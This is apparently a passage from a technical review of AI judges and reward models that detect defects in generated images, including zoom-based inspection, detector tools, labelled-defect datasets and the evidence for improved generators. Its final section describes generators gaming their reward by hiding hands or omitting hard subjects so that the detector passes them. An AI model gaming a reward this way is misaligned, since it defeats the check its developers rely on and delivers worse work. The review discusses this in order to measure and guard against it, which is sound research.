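Helm and Gurevych found a similar pattern on four benchmarks of ordinary visual questions. Earlier zooming methods had improved on the original Qwen2.5-VL by up to 18.6 points, but training without a zoom tool produced 15 of those points.

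Suppose a developer trains a judge to zoom, and its recall on malformed hands rises from 40% to 60%. To tell whether zooming caused the improvement, the developer would also need to test the same judge with cropping turned off, and another judge trained on the same images without crops. All three tests would need to include well-formed hands, to count false alarms. Zooming could account for a larger share of the gain on defects than on the questions in these studies, but that share is still unknown.

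Training without tools can also improve a judge's perception. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that learning people's preferences had damaged the perception of the judge HPSv3. On one set of questions about positions, HPSv3's base model was right 97.0% of the time and HPSv3 85.9%. They added training pairs that show one image with two prompts, only one of them correct, so the judge can't choose by picking the better-looking image. Generators trained with the resulting judge improved by an average of 5.5% on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colors and positions.

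### Detectors and text readers as tools

A judge can also pass part of the work to a specialized program. *A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation* (2025) describes a vision-language model that breaks an evaluation into smaller questions, chooses a tool for each, and scores the image based on the results. One tool locates objects and another maps the relations between them.

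Using tools can make judges more accurate. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) combines an object detector with Qwen2-VL to check whether an edited image follows its instruction. The combination agreed with people 81.3% of the time, compared with 75.2% for Qwen2-VL alone.

But detectors make mistakes too. *ABACUS* (2026), which checks counts in edited images, found a single detector too unreliable, so it requires two to agree. In *NumBench* (2026), replacing a group of detectors with any one of them changed the overall counting score by at least 0.10. Detectors also found fewer objects, with less confidence, when the objects were small and crowded, which is when a judge most needs help.

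*ABACUS* tests a counting tool by comparing its count with the number of objects people see in the image. Developers could easily compare it with the number in the instruction instead, but then a tool that simply repeated that number would look accurate whenever the image was right and would never catch a wrong one.

These tools cover only some defects. A detector can correctly find three people without flagging that one of them has three arms. Text readers can catch misspellings, but TextPecker's tests showed that they often miss deformed letters.

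### What happens to generators trained with these tools?

Developers already use detectors and text-recognition tools as rewards. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a common version, in which an image scores 1 if detectors confirm every requested object, count and color, and 0 otherwise. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) trained a generator with this reward and another for text, and shows examples of better composition and lettering. *D2D* (2025) uses a detector to steer a generator toward the right number of objects. People who counted the objects without knowing which method made each image confirmed that D2D came closer to the requested numbers than other methods did.

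Specialized rewards can leave gaps. In *Mage-Flow* (2026), each training prompt goes to exactly one evaluator, which either reads text, judges visual quality, or checks the content. If a prompt for a woman holding a sign that reads "OPEN" goes to the text reader, the image gets full marks for the right word even if her hand has six fingers. The text reward also doesn't penalize extra lettering, because it gives full marks if the requested words appear anywhere within longer text.

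Most results for judges that inspect images more flexibly come from image editing. *SpatialReward* (Long, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to draw boxes around the edited objects before scoring. The judge refers back to these boxes in its explanation, but doesn't crop the image. An editing model trained on its scores gained 0.90 points on a benchmark, compared with 0.45 when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Some of that difference probably comes from the SpatialReward judge's 260,000 training examples, which GPT-4.1 didn't have.

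The boxes in SpatialReward also do nothing for malformed parts. The judge uses them to check whether the edit followed the instruction and left the rest of the image alone. It scores naturalness and artifacts separately, from the whole picture and without boxes, and then combines the two:

reward = (edit score)^0.8 × (visual quality score)^0.2

Halving the visual quality score lowers the reward by only 13%, so an otherwise correct edit with a malformed hand can still get most of the reward.

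*RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge "tools" that are written procedures for tasks such as reading text or counting objects, which the judge carries out itself. Together with written scoring guidelines, these procedures raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on comparisons of edited images from 30.3% to 45.7% without retraining the model. Better instructions can therefore help a judge a great deal, even without a closer view of the image.

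Training an editing model on scores from RewardHarness raised its overall benchmark score from 3.32 to 3.52 but lowered its object-removal score from 2.90 to 2.19. Training on an ordinary reward model, EditReward, also lowered the object-removal score, to 2.58. The overall gain would have hidden the drop in object removal if Zhang and colleagues hadn't reported each type of edit separately.

### Limits of a closer look

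A judge has to suspect a region before it zooms in on it, so zooming can remove false alarms but can't catch defects the judge never suspected. Suppose a first look raises suspicions about 60 of 100 defective images and 30 of 100 sound ones. Crops then confirm 54 of the 60 defective images and clear 27 of the 30 sound ones. The false alarm rate falls from 30% to 3%, but recall is only 54%. Even perfect crops couldn't raise recall above 60%, because the judge never zooms in on the other 40 defective images.

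Finding the only muffin in a grid of chihuahuas was harder for models than identifying the photograph in a numbered cell. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each task for the largest grids, which had 256 cells.

| Model | Numbered cell | Only muffin |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without zooming | 58.5 | 18.3 |
| Mini-o3, with many zooms allowed | 57.4 | 19.9 |
| Trained with the contrastive reward | 71.5 | 14.3 |
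| Trained with a fixed bonus for zooming and answering correctly | 75.3 | 32.0 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 0.4 |

The contrastive reward helped when the question named the cell but not when the model had to search. Judging a picture with an unknown defect is more like searching. Unnecessary zooming can also lower scores. When a single photograph filled the whole image, the model trained with the contrastive reward scored 87.3% without the tool and 76.0% with it.

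If a judge inspects every hand and face, as Burgess and colleagues do with fixed crops, it doesn't first have to pick out which regions might be flawed. But each check can produce a false alarm, so checking more regions makes it more likely that an image without flaws will be flagged.

Crops also remove context. A crop of two red cups can't show whether they are to the left of the bowls, and a well-drawn third arm looks wrong only when the rest of the body is visible. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) measured a related effect in models that detect AI-generated images. Cropping lowered the average recall of general vision-language models by 12.8 points. Most of the drop occurred when the crop removed useful clues such as watermarks and captions. When it removed neither, recall rose by about a point. Zoom-IQA reduces the loss of context by keeping the whole image beside the crop.

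The final limit is speed. A training run of 500 steps, with 256 images per step, needs 128,000 scores. At the speeds Liang and colleagues measured, this would take DeQA about 45 minutes and Zoom-IQA about 2.4 hours on one processor. That is practical for a small model that zooms in at most once, but a larger judge that makes several calls per image could easily become the slowest part of training.

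Developers can reduce the computation needed by training a small judge to imitate a large one. *Z-Reward* (2026) did this with a judge that reasons in words before scoring. The 27-billion-parameter judge agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time, and a 9-billion-parameter version that skips the written reasoning agreed 88.6% of the time. Copying a judge that zooms may be harder, because the small judge would have to detect from the full image alone what the large one detected in a crop.

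## Do judges trained on labelled defects close the gap?

A small open model trained on labeled defects can detect defects better than much larger general models, but the best-documented example still misses more than a third of the defective images in its own test. There is also little evidence that people see fewer defects in images from generators trained on these judges' scores.

Most reward models learn from overall preferences instead. A person sees two images for the same prompt and picks one, and the label doesn't record why. If the person prefers a dramatic portrait with fused fingers to a dull one with normal hands, the model learns to favor the first picture, including its fused fingers.

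The difference shows up in RichHF-18K, a set of about 18,000 generated images that people rated on four qualities and marked for faulty regions. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several scorers with the ratings for plausibility, which covers distortions and unnatural details. PickScore, which was trained on preferences, correlated at 0.01 with those ratings, while ResNet-50, a much simpler image classifier, reached 0.50 after training on the set. PickScore is at a disadvantage here because it learned to compare images made from the same prompt, and this test covers many prompts, but a correlation near zero suggests that it learned little about plausibility.

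### Label, heat map or box

Judges trained on defects return one of three kinds of output. Suppose a picture shows a woman whose left hand has six fingers:

| Output | What the judge returns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Image-level label | "Abnormal human anatomy," with the subtype "hand" | Which hand is wrong |
| Heat map | A bright patch over the left hand | What is wrong with it |
| Box with a description | Coordinates, "the left hand has six fingers," and an importance of 60 out of 100 | The exact outline of the fault |

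Labels are the quickest to collect, so they suit very large datasets. Heat maps can show faults with no clear edge, but a bright patch may cover one defect or several. Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on boxed defects that the size of each patch in RichHF-18K also depends on a radius the annotators chose. A language model can write a box as four numbers, but it can't write a heat map as text, so the ImageDoctor judge needs an extra network to draw one.

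Boxes work less well for mismatches with the prompt. When a prompt asked for a ballerina doing a star jump upside down and the picture showed her upright, the box had to cover her whole body. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average box for a mismatch covers about ten times the area of one for a malformed part.

### 340,000 labeled images

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MagicMirror*, built the largest of these datasets. They generated images from 50,000 prompts with FLUX.1, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 3 and other generators, and people labelled 343,269 of them. Almost half, 169,501, had a defect. An image can have several labels, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

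| Kind of defect | Share of defective images (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human anatomy | 61.5 | A hand with the wrong number of fingers |
| Interaction between elements | 36.6 | One solid object passing through another |
| Object shape | 21.9 | Parts joined in an impossible way |
| Animal anatomy | 13.8 | A misshapen leg |
| Attributes | 0.5 | A mosquito larger than a hand |

Some kinds have subtypes. Malformed hands alone appear in 32% of the defective images.

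The labeling rules leave some defects unmarked. Annotators ignored errors in text and any fault they couldn't identify within three seconds, such as one in a small or blurred background object. They usually marked only the two most obvious problems in an image. A judge that learns these labels perfectly will pass a garbled sign and may pass a fused hand at the back of a group portrait.

Wang and colleagues used the data to train MagicAssessor, a judge based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first trained it to imitate 1,294 explanations that GPT-4o had written from people's labels and notes. They then used reinforcement learning and changed the mix of images in two ways. Half the images in each batch had no defects, and the other half was divided equally among the four common kinds of defect. The researchers also added extra copies of images that showed difficult subjects correctly, especially hands.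 Generators get hands wrong so often that a judge could otherwise learn to flag every hand.

The reward has several levels:

reward = consistency × (8 × format + 4 × verdict + 2 × kind + 1 × subtype)

Consistency is 1 if a separate language model finds that the explanation supports the answer, and 0 if not. The format and verdict terms are also either 0 or 1, while the other two can give partial credit. For an image with a malformed hand, consistent and properly formatted answers would earn:

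| Judge's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Defective: human anatomy, hand | 15 |
| Defective: human anatomy, foot | 14 |
| Defective: object shape | 12 |
| Sound | 8 |

The reward is seven points higher for the best answer than for a miss, and four of those points come from calling the image defective. The reward therefore encourages the right verdict more than it encourages finding the right fault, and SalArt-VQA showed that judges can easily reach the right verdict without finding the right fault.

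### A real improvement in detection

The next table compares MagicAssessor with general models on 17,366 test images, half of them defective. The false alarm rates and d′ values are estimates from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | False alarm rate (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 36.0 | 56.7 | 27 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 62.2 | 19 | 0.4 |
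| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.8 | 57.3 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6 | 55.8 | 63 | 0.5 |
| MagicAssessor | 63.8 | 77.6 | 18 | 1.3 |

MagicAssessor caught many more defects than the model it started from and raised fewer false alarms, so training did more than lower its threshold for flagging an image. F1 reflects little of this improvement. MagicAssessor scored 0.70 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.66, but flagging every image would have scored 0.67.

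The comparison favors MagicAssessor somewhat, because it had learned the annotators' exceptions. If a general model correctly noticed a small fault in the background, that would count as a false alarm. The general models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover judges from 2026.

Objects remained difficult for MagicAssessor, which caught 62% of the human anatomy defects and 66% of the animal ones, but only 36% of the malformed objects. Only a third of its reports of malformed objects were correct. A shortage of examples probably isn't the whole explanation, because MagicAssessor had almost 35,000 training images with such faults, and Burgess and colleagues' prompting system, which gave judges ten labeled examples at a time, had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues blame the huge variety of objects.

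The labels seem to matter more than the elaborate reward. A version trained only to imitate the labels, without reinforcement learning, had an F1 of 0.71 and an estimated d′ of 1.1. Reinforcement learning mainly helped the judge name the kind of defect. For example, it raised recall on malformed objects from 8% to 36%.

Without balanced batches, the judge flagged 97% of the defective images but also about 84% of the sound ones. Its recall on interaction faults fell from 46% to 1%, although more than a third of the defective images have one. Training on labeled defects can therefore make a judge miss even a common fault if another fault is more common.

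Adding correct hands had a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues write that leaving them out lowered precision on human anatomy, but in their results precision rose slightly, from 89.6% to 90.1%, and recall fell from 62% to 56%.

### When people draw different boxes

Zhang and colleagues had 112 people draw boxes around defects and briefly describe each one. Gemini 3 Pro then expanded the descriptions and rated each defect's severity on a five-level scale. When people rated 500 of the boxes, they chose the same level as Gemini 65% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time.

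The resulting detector is based on Qwen3-VL-4B. Another 16 people also marked the test images, which shows how closely careful annotators agree. The next table covers malformed parts and other visual faults, but not mismatches with the prompt. Recall is estimated by assuming that the test images contain such faults as often as the whole dataset does. In the last column, a box counts as correct if its overlap with an original box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

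| Judge | Estimated recall (%) | False alarm rate (%) | Estimated d′ | F1 for boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95 | 88 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 92 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Detector, imitation only | 77 | 30 | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| Detector, with reinforcement learning | 82 | 44 | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Second group of people | 76 | 23 | 1.5 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 drew at least one box on almost every image in this test, which lists many kinds of defect and asks for a box around each. On SalArt-VQA, which asked whether an image had an obvious abnormality, it flagged under 5% of defective images and no real photographs.

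The trained detector distinguishes faulty images from sound ones much better than either general model. Reinforcement learning made it report more defects but apparently didn't improve this ability. Zhang and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged during the imitation stage, so any improvement there came from better use of the visual information the model already had. Training the encoder too made the boxes less accurate. This fits the evidence that judges encode many details they don't use.

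These scores are hard to interpret because people disagree about where to draw the boxes, as the last row shows. If each group of people had drawn 100 boxes, only about 28 would have matched. Zhang and colleagues call this level of agreement an upper bound for the detector, but a version that skipped the written reasoning scored slightly higher, at 0.29. A model can learn the original annotators' habits from thousands of examples, such as whether to box a finger or the whole hand. The second group didn't have that chance, so a model can outscore them without being better at seeing defects.

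Pinterest accounts for disagreement between raters when training its defect models, which check product photographs after a generator has added a background or extended the picture. Two trained raters review each output. According to *Pinterest Canvas*, the models learn to predict the probability that a rater will report a defect, so an image that only one rater flagged gets an intermediate target. A score near the middle can mean that people disagree or that the model's prediction is uncertain.

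These models are vision transformers, which return a score rather than text. They compare the output with the original photograph, which shows what the product should look like. Increasing the input size from 224 by 224 pixels to 416 by 608 also widens a 10-pixel detail to about 27 pixels. Pinterest reports that giving the models the original photograph improved detection, but gives no separate result for the larger input.

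### Giving a general judge specialist reports

A developer can also leave the general judge as it is and give it the findings of specialized models. *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, by Do, Yoon and colleagues, describes such a system, called AutoRater. For generated images, the judge receives a list of detected objects, a description of the picture's aesthetics, a quality score, and the share of the image that a defect locator marks as damaged.

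That last number is little help with small defects. A malformed hand 96 pixels across covers about 0.9% of a 1,024-pixel square image, so the judge would receive a value of 0.009, where 0 means no damage. A box around the hand or a crop of it would be far more useful.

The next table shows how the reports changed agreement with people. The first two rows give correlations with human ratings of single images, and the others give the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the image people preferred.

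| Test | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIGIQA-30K, single images | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| ImageReward, single images | 0.32 → 0.39 | 0.32 → 0.34 |
| ImageReward, pairs | 57.7 → 58.0 | 61.8 → 60.8 |
| Edited photographs, pairs | 64.4 → 66.7 | 78.2 → 74.6 |

The reports helped with single images but made Gemini worse at choosing between two. In one pair of edited photographs, GPT-4o first chose the wrong image. It switched to the right one when given a face-matching tool, then back to the wrong one when given more tools.

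Training a judge to use the reports worked better. InternVL3-8B's correlation on AIGIQA-30K rose from 0.72 to 0.77 with ordinary training, and to 0.85 when it also had the reports. Most of this gain may be unrelated to defects, because the quality score was usually the most useful report for single images, and GPT-4o's best combination on AIGIQA-30K left out the defect locator. Do and colleagues measured agreement with overall ratings and preferences, and a judge can improve on that measure while still missing malformed hands.

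### New generators and unlabeled defects

Generators change faster than labeled datasets. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that most of ImageDoctor's training images came from older models such as Stable Diffusion XL. Zhang and colleagues show examples from newer generators in which ImageDoctor's heat maps mark well-formed faces and hands as defects. They chose the examples, so these don't show how often the error occurs, but we would expect it from a judge that rarely saw well-formed hands in training.

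The best numerical test runs in the opposite direction, from newer images to older ones. Without any training on RichHF-18K, Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged 70% of the images there that had artifacts, and 97% of its flags were correct. But about 93% of the test images have an artifact, so even random flags would be correct about 93% of the time. By a rough estimate, the detector wrongly flagged 19 of the 69 images without one. Its d′ would then be about 1.1, the same as on its own test set, which suggests that it transferred well. Older generators probably make cruder mistakes, though, so this doesn't show that the detector would work as well on images from newer ones.

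A judge that misses more defects in images from unfamiliar generators could rank those generators too high. MagicBench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, uses MagicAssessor to rank 14 generators by the share of their images that pass. GPT-Image-1 came first with 63.1% and FLUX.1-dev second with 62.2%, but MagicAssessor was trained on images from FLUX.1-dev and not from GPT-Image-1. Suppose 40% of each generator's images are defective, and MagicAssessor catches 64% of the defective images from FLUX.1-dev but only 50% of those from GPT-Image-1. GPT-Image-1 would then lead by about 5.6 points without being any better. The actual lead of 0.9 points is too small to trust unless people also check a sample of images from each generator.

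It is harder to tell whether a judge can detect kinds of defect that weren't labelled in its training data, because the test set usually has the same gaps. MagicAssessor's test set doesn't measure how it handles garbled text, since the annotators marked images with garbled text as defect-free unless something else was wrong. Attribute faults were labelled, but in only 561 training images, and Wang and colleagues report no separate score for them. Specialized tools such as TextPecker can cover a gap only if the developer has noticed it.

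### Who measured the improvement?

People supplied the reference labels or ratings for all these judges, but they checked the resulting images in only two cases.

| System | Claimed improvement | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| MagicAssessor | Better detection | People's labels |
| | Ranking of generators | MagicAssessor itself |
| ImageDoctor | Better scores and heat maps | People's ratings and marks |
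| | A better generator | Three automatic scorers |
| Boxed-defect detector | Better detection | People's boxes |
| | A better generator | Five automatic scorers |
| | Better repairs to finished images | People, and the same detector |
| AutoRater | Better agreement with preferences | People's ratings and choices |
| Pinterest's defect models | More images that pass review | People |

ImageDoctor improved most over the earlier RichHF model at judging how well images match their prompts. Its average correlation with people's ratings was 0.74, compared with 0.64 for RichHF when Guo and colleagues ran it themselves. On plausibility, which is more closely related to malformed parts, the correlation rose only from 0.70 to 0.73.

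Guo and colleagues also claim that training a generator with ImageDoctor gives a 10% improvement over single-score rewards. The figure appears to come from one automatic scorer, ImageReward, which gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 1.002 after training on PickScore and 1.100 after training on ImageDoctor's scores and heat maps. On the other two scorers, the difference was 2 to 3%. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in only 133 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs, which makes it a weak measure of defects, and the result doesn't show that the generator drew 10% fewer malformed parts.

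The way the heat map enters training may also limit its effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, the public code calculates one advantage for the whole image and multiplies it at each location by 1 minus the heat map's value. Suppose the map gives a malformed hand 0.8 and everything else 0:

| Advantage of the whole image | Signal at the hand | Signal elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.2 | +1 |
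| −1 | −0.2 | −1 |

Training reinforces a defective hand less than the rest of a good image, as intended, but in a bad image it also discourages the hand less than the sound parts around it.

Zhang and colleagues trained two other generators with ImageDoctor's heat maps. The average of five automatic scores worsened by 1.0% for FLUX.1-dev and 5.1% for Qwen-Image. Their own method, which combines UnifiedReward with penalties inside the boxes, improved the same averages by 2.4% and 1.1%. However, they are competitors of the ImageDoctor team, and they chose their penalty settings on the same prompts they used for the final comparison.

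The Qwen-Image results also suggest that the boxes mostly limited how much training changed the generator. Training on UnifiedReward alone raised HPSv3, a preference score, by 16% but lowered the estimated probability that a picture was real by 23%. With the boxes, HPSv3 rose by 1.4% and the probability by 3%, and none of the five scores moved by more than 3%, so the generator may have stayed close to the original.

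Two people compared 873 pairs of images from Zhang and colleagues' editing experiment, which used GPT-Image-1.5, without knowing how each image had been edited. They saw no difference in 87% of pairs, preferred the image edited with the detector's boxes in 10.3%, and preferred the one edited with only the caption in 2.8%. Their preferences support the detector's own count, which also favored the boxes.

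The most practical evidence comes from Pinterest, whose system generates several candidates, uses the defect model to choose one, and sends it to human raters. Choosing between two candidates raised the share that passed by 7% in relative terms, and choosing among eight raised it by 10%. In one of Pinterest's tests, 58% of single images had no defect. If each candidate independently had that chance of being defect-free, a perfect judge choosing between two would raise the share to 83%, a relative gain of 42%. Real candidates often fail together, for instance when the system has cut the product out badly, so the defect model's errors don't account for the whole shortfall.

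### Could a generator learn to evade the detector?

None of these studies directly tests whether a generator learns to make defects that its detector misses. Pinterest largely avoids this problem by using its models to select images rather than to train the generator, and people still review the selected images.

Generators can already avoid some defects by leaving out whatever is hard to draw. When Wang and colleagues built MagicBench, they found that some generators produced images that hid people's hands or omitted the requested subject. They had to prompt generators to show the subject, use another model to check that it was there, and count its absence as a fault. A developer who uses a detector as a reward would need a similar check, or the generator could get full marks by hiding every hand.

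Even without such tricks, training would leave the defects that the detector consistently misses. Under the earlier formula, with a heavy penalty and fixed misses, a generator that starts with 30% defective images would end with about 16% if it trained on MagicAssessor's verdicts. That would be a worthwhile improvement over the result with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, which would be about 27%.

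A second detector could catch some of the defective images that MagicAssessor passes, but it should be as different as possible from the first. MagicAssessor, ImageDoctor and the detector from Zhang and colleagues all started from Qwen vision-language models and learned from explanations written by GPT-4o or a Gemini model. The three detectors may therefore miss some of the same defects, even though their annotators differed.
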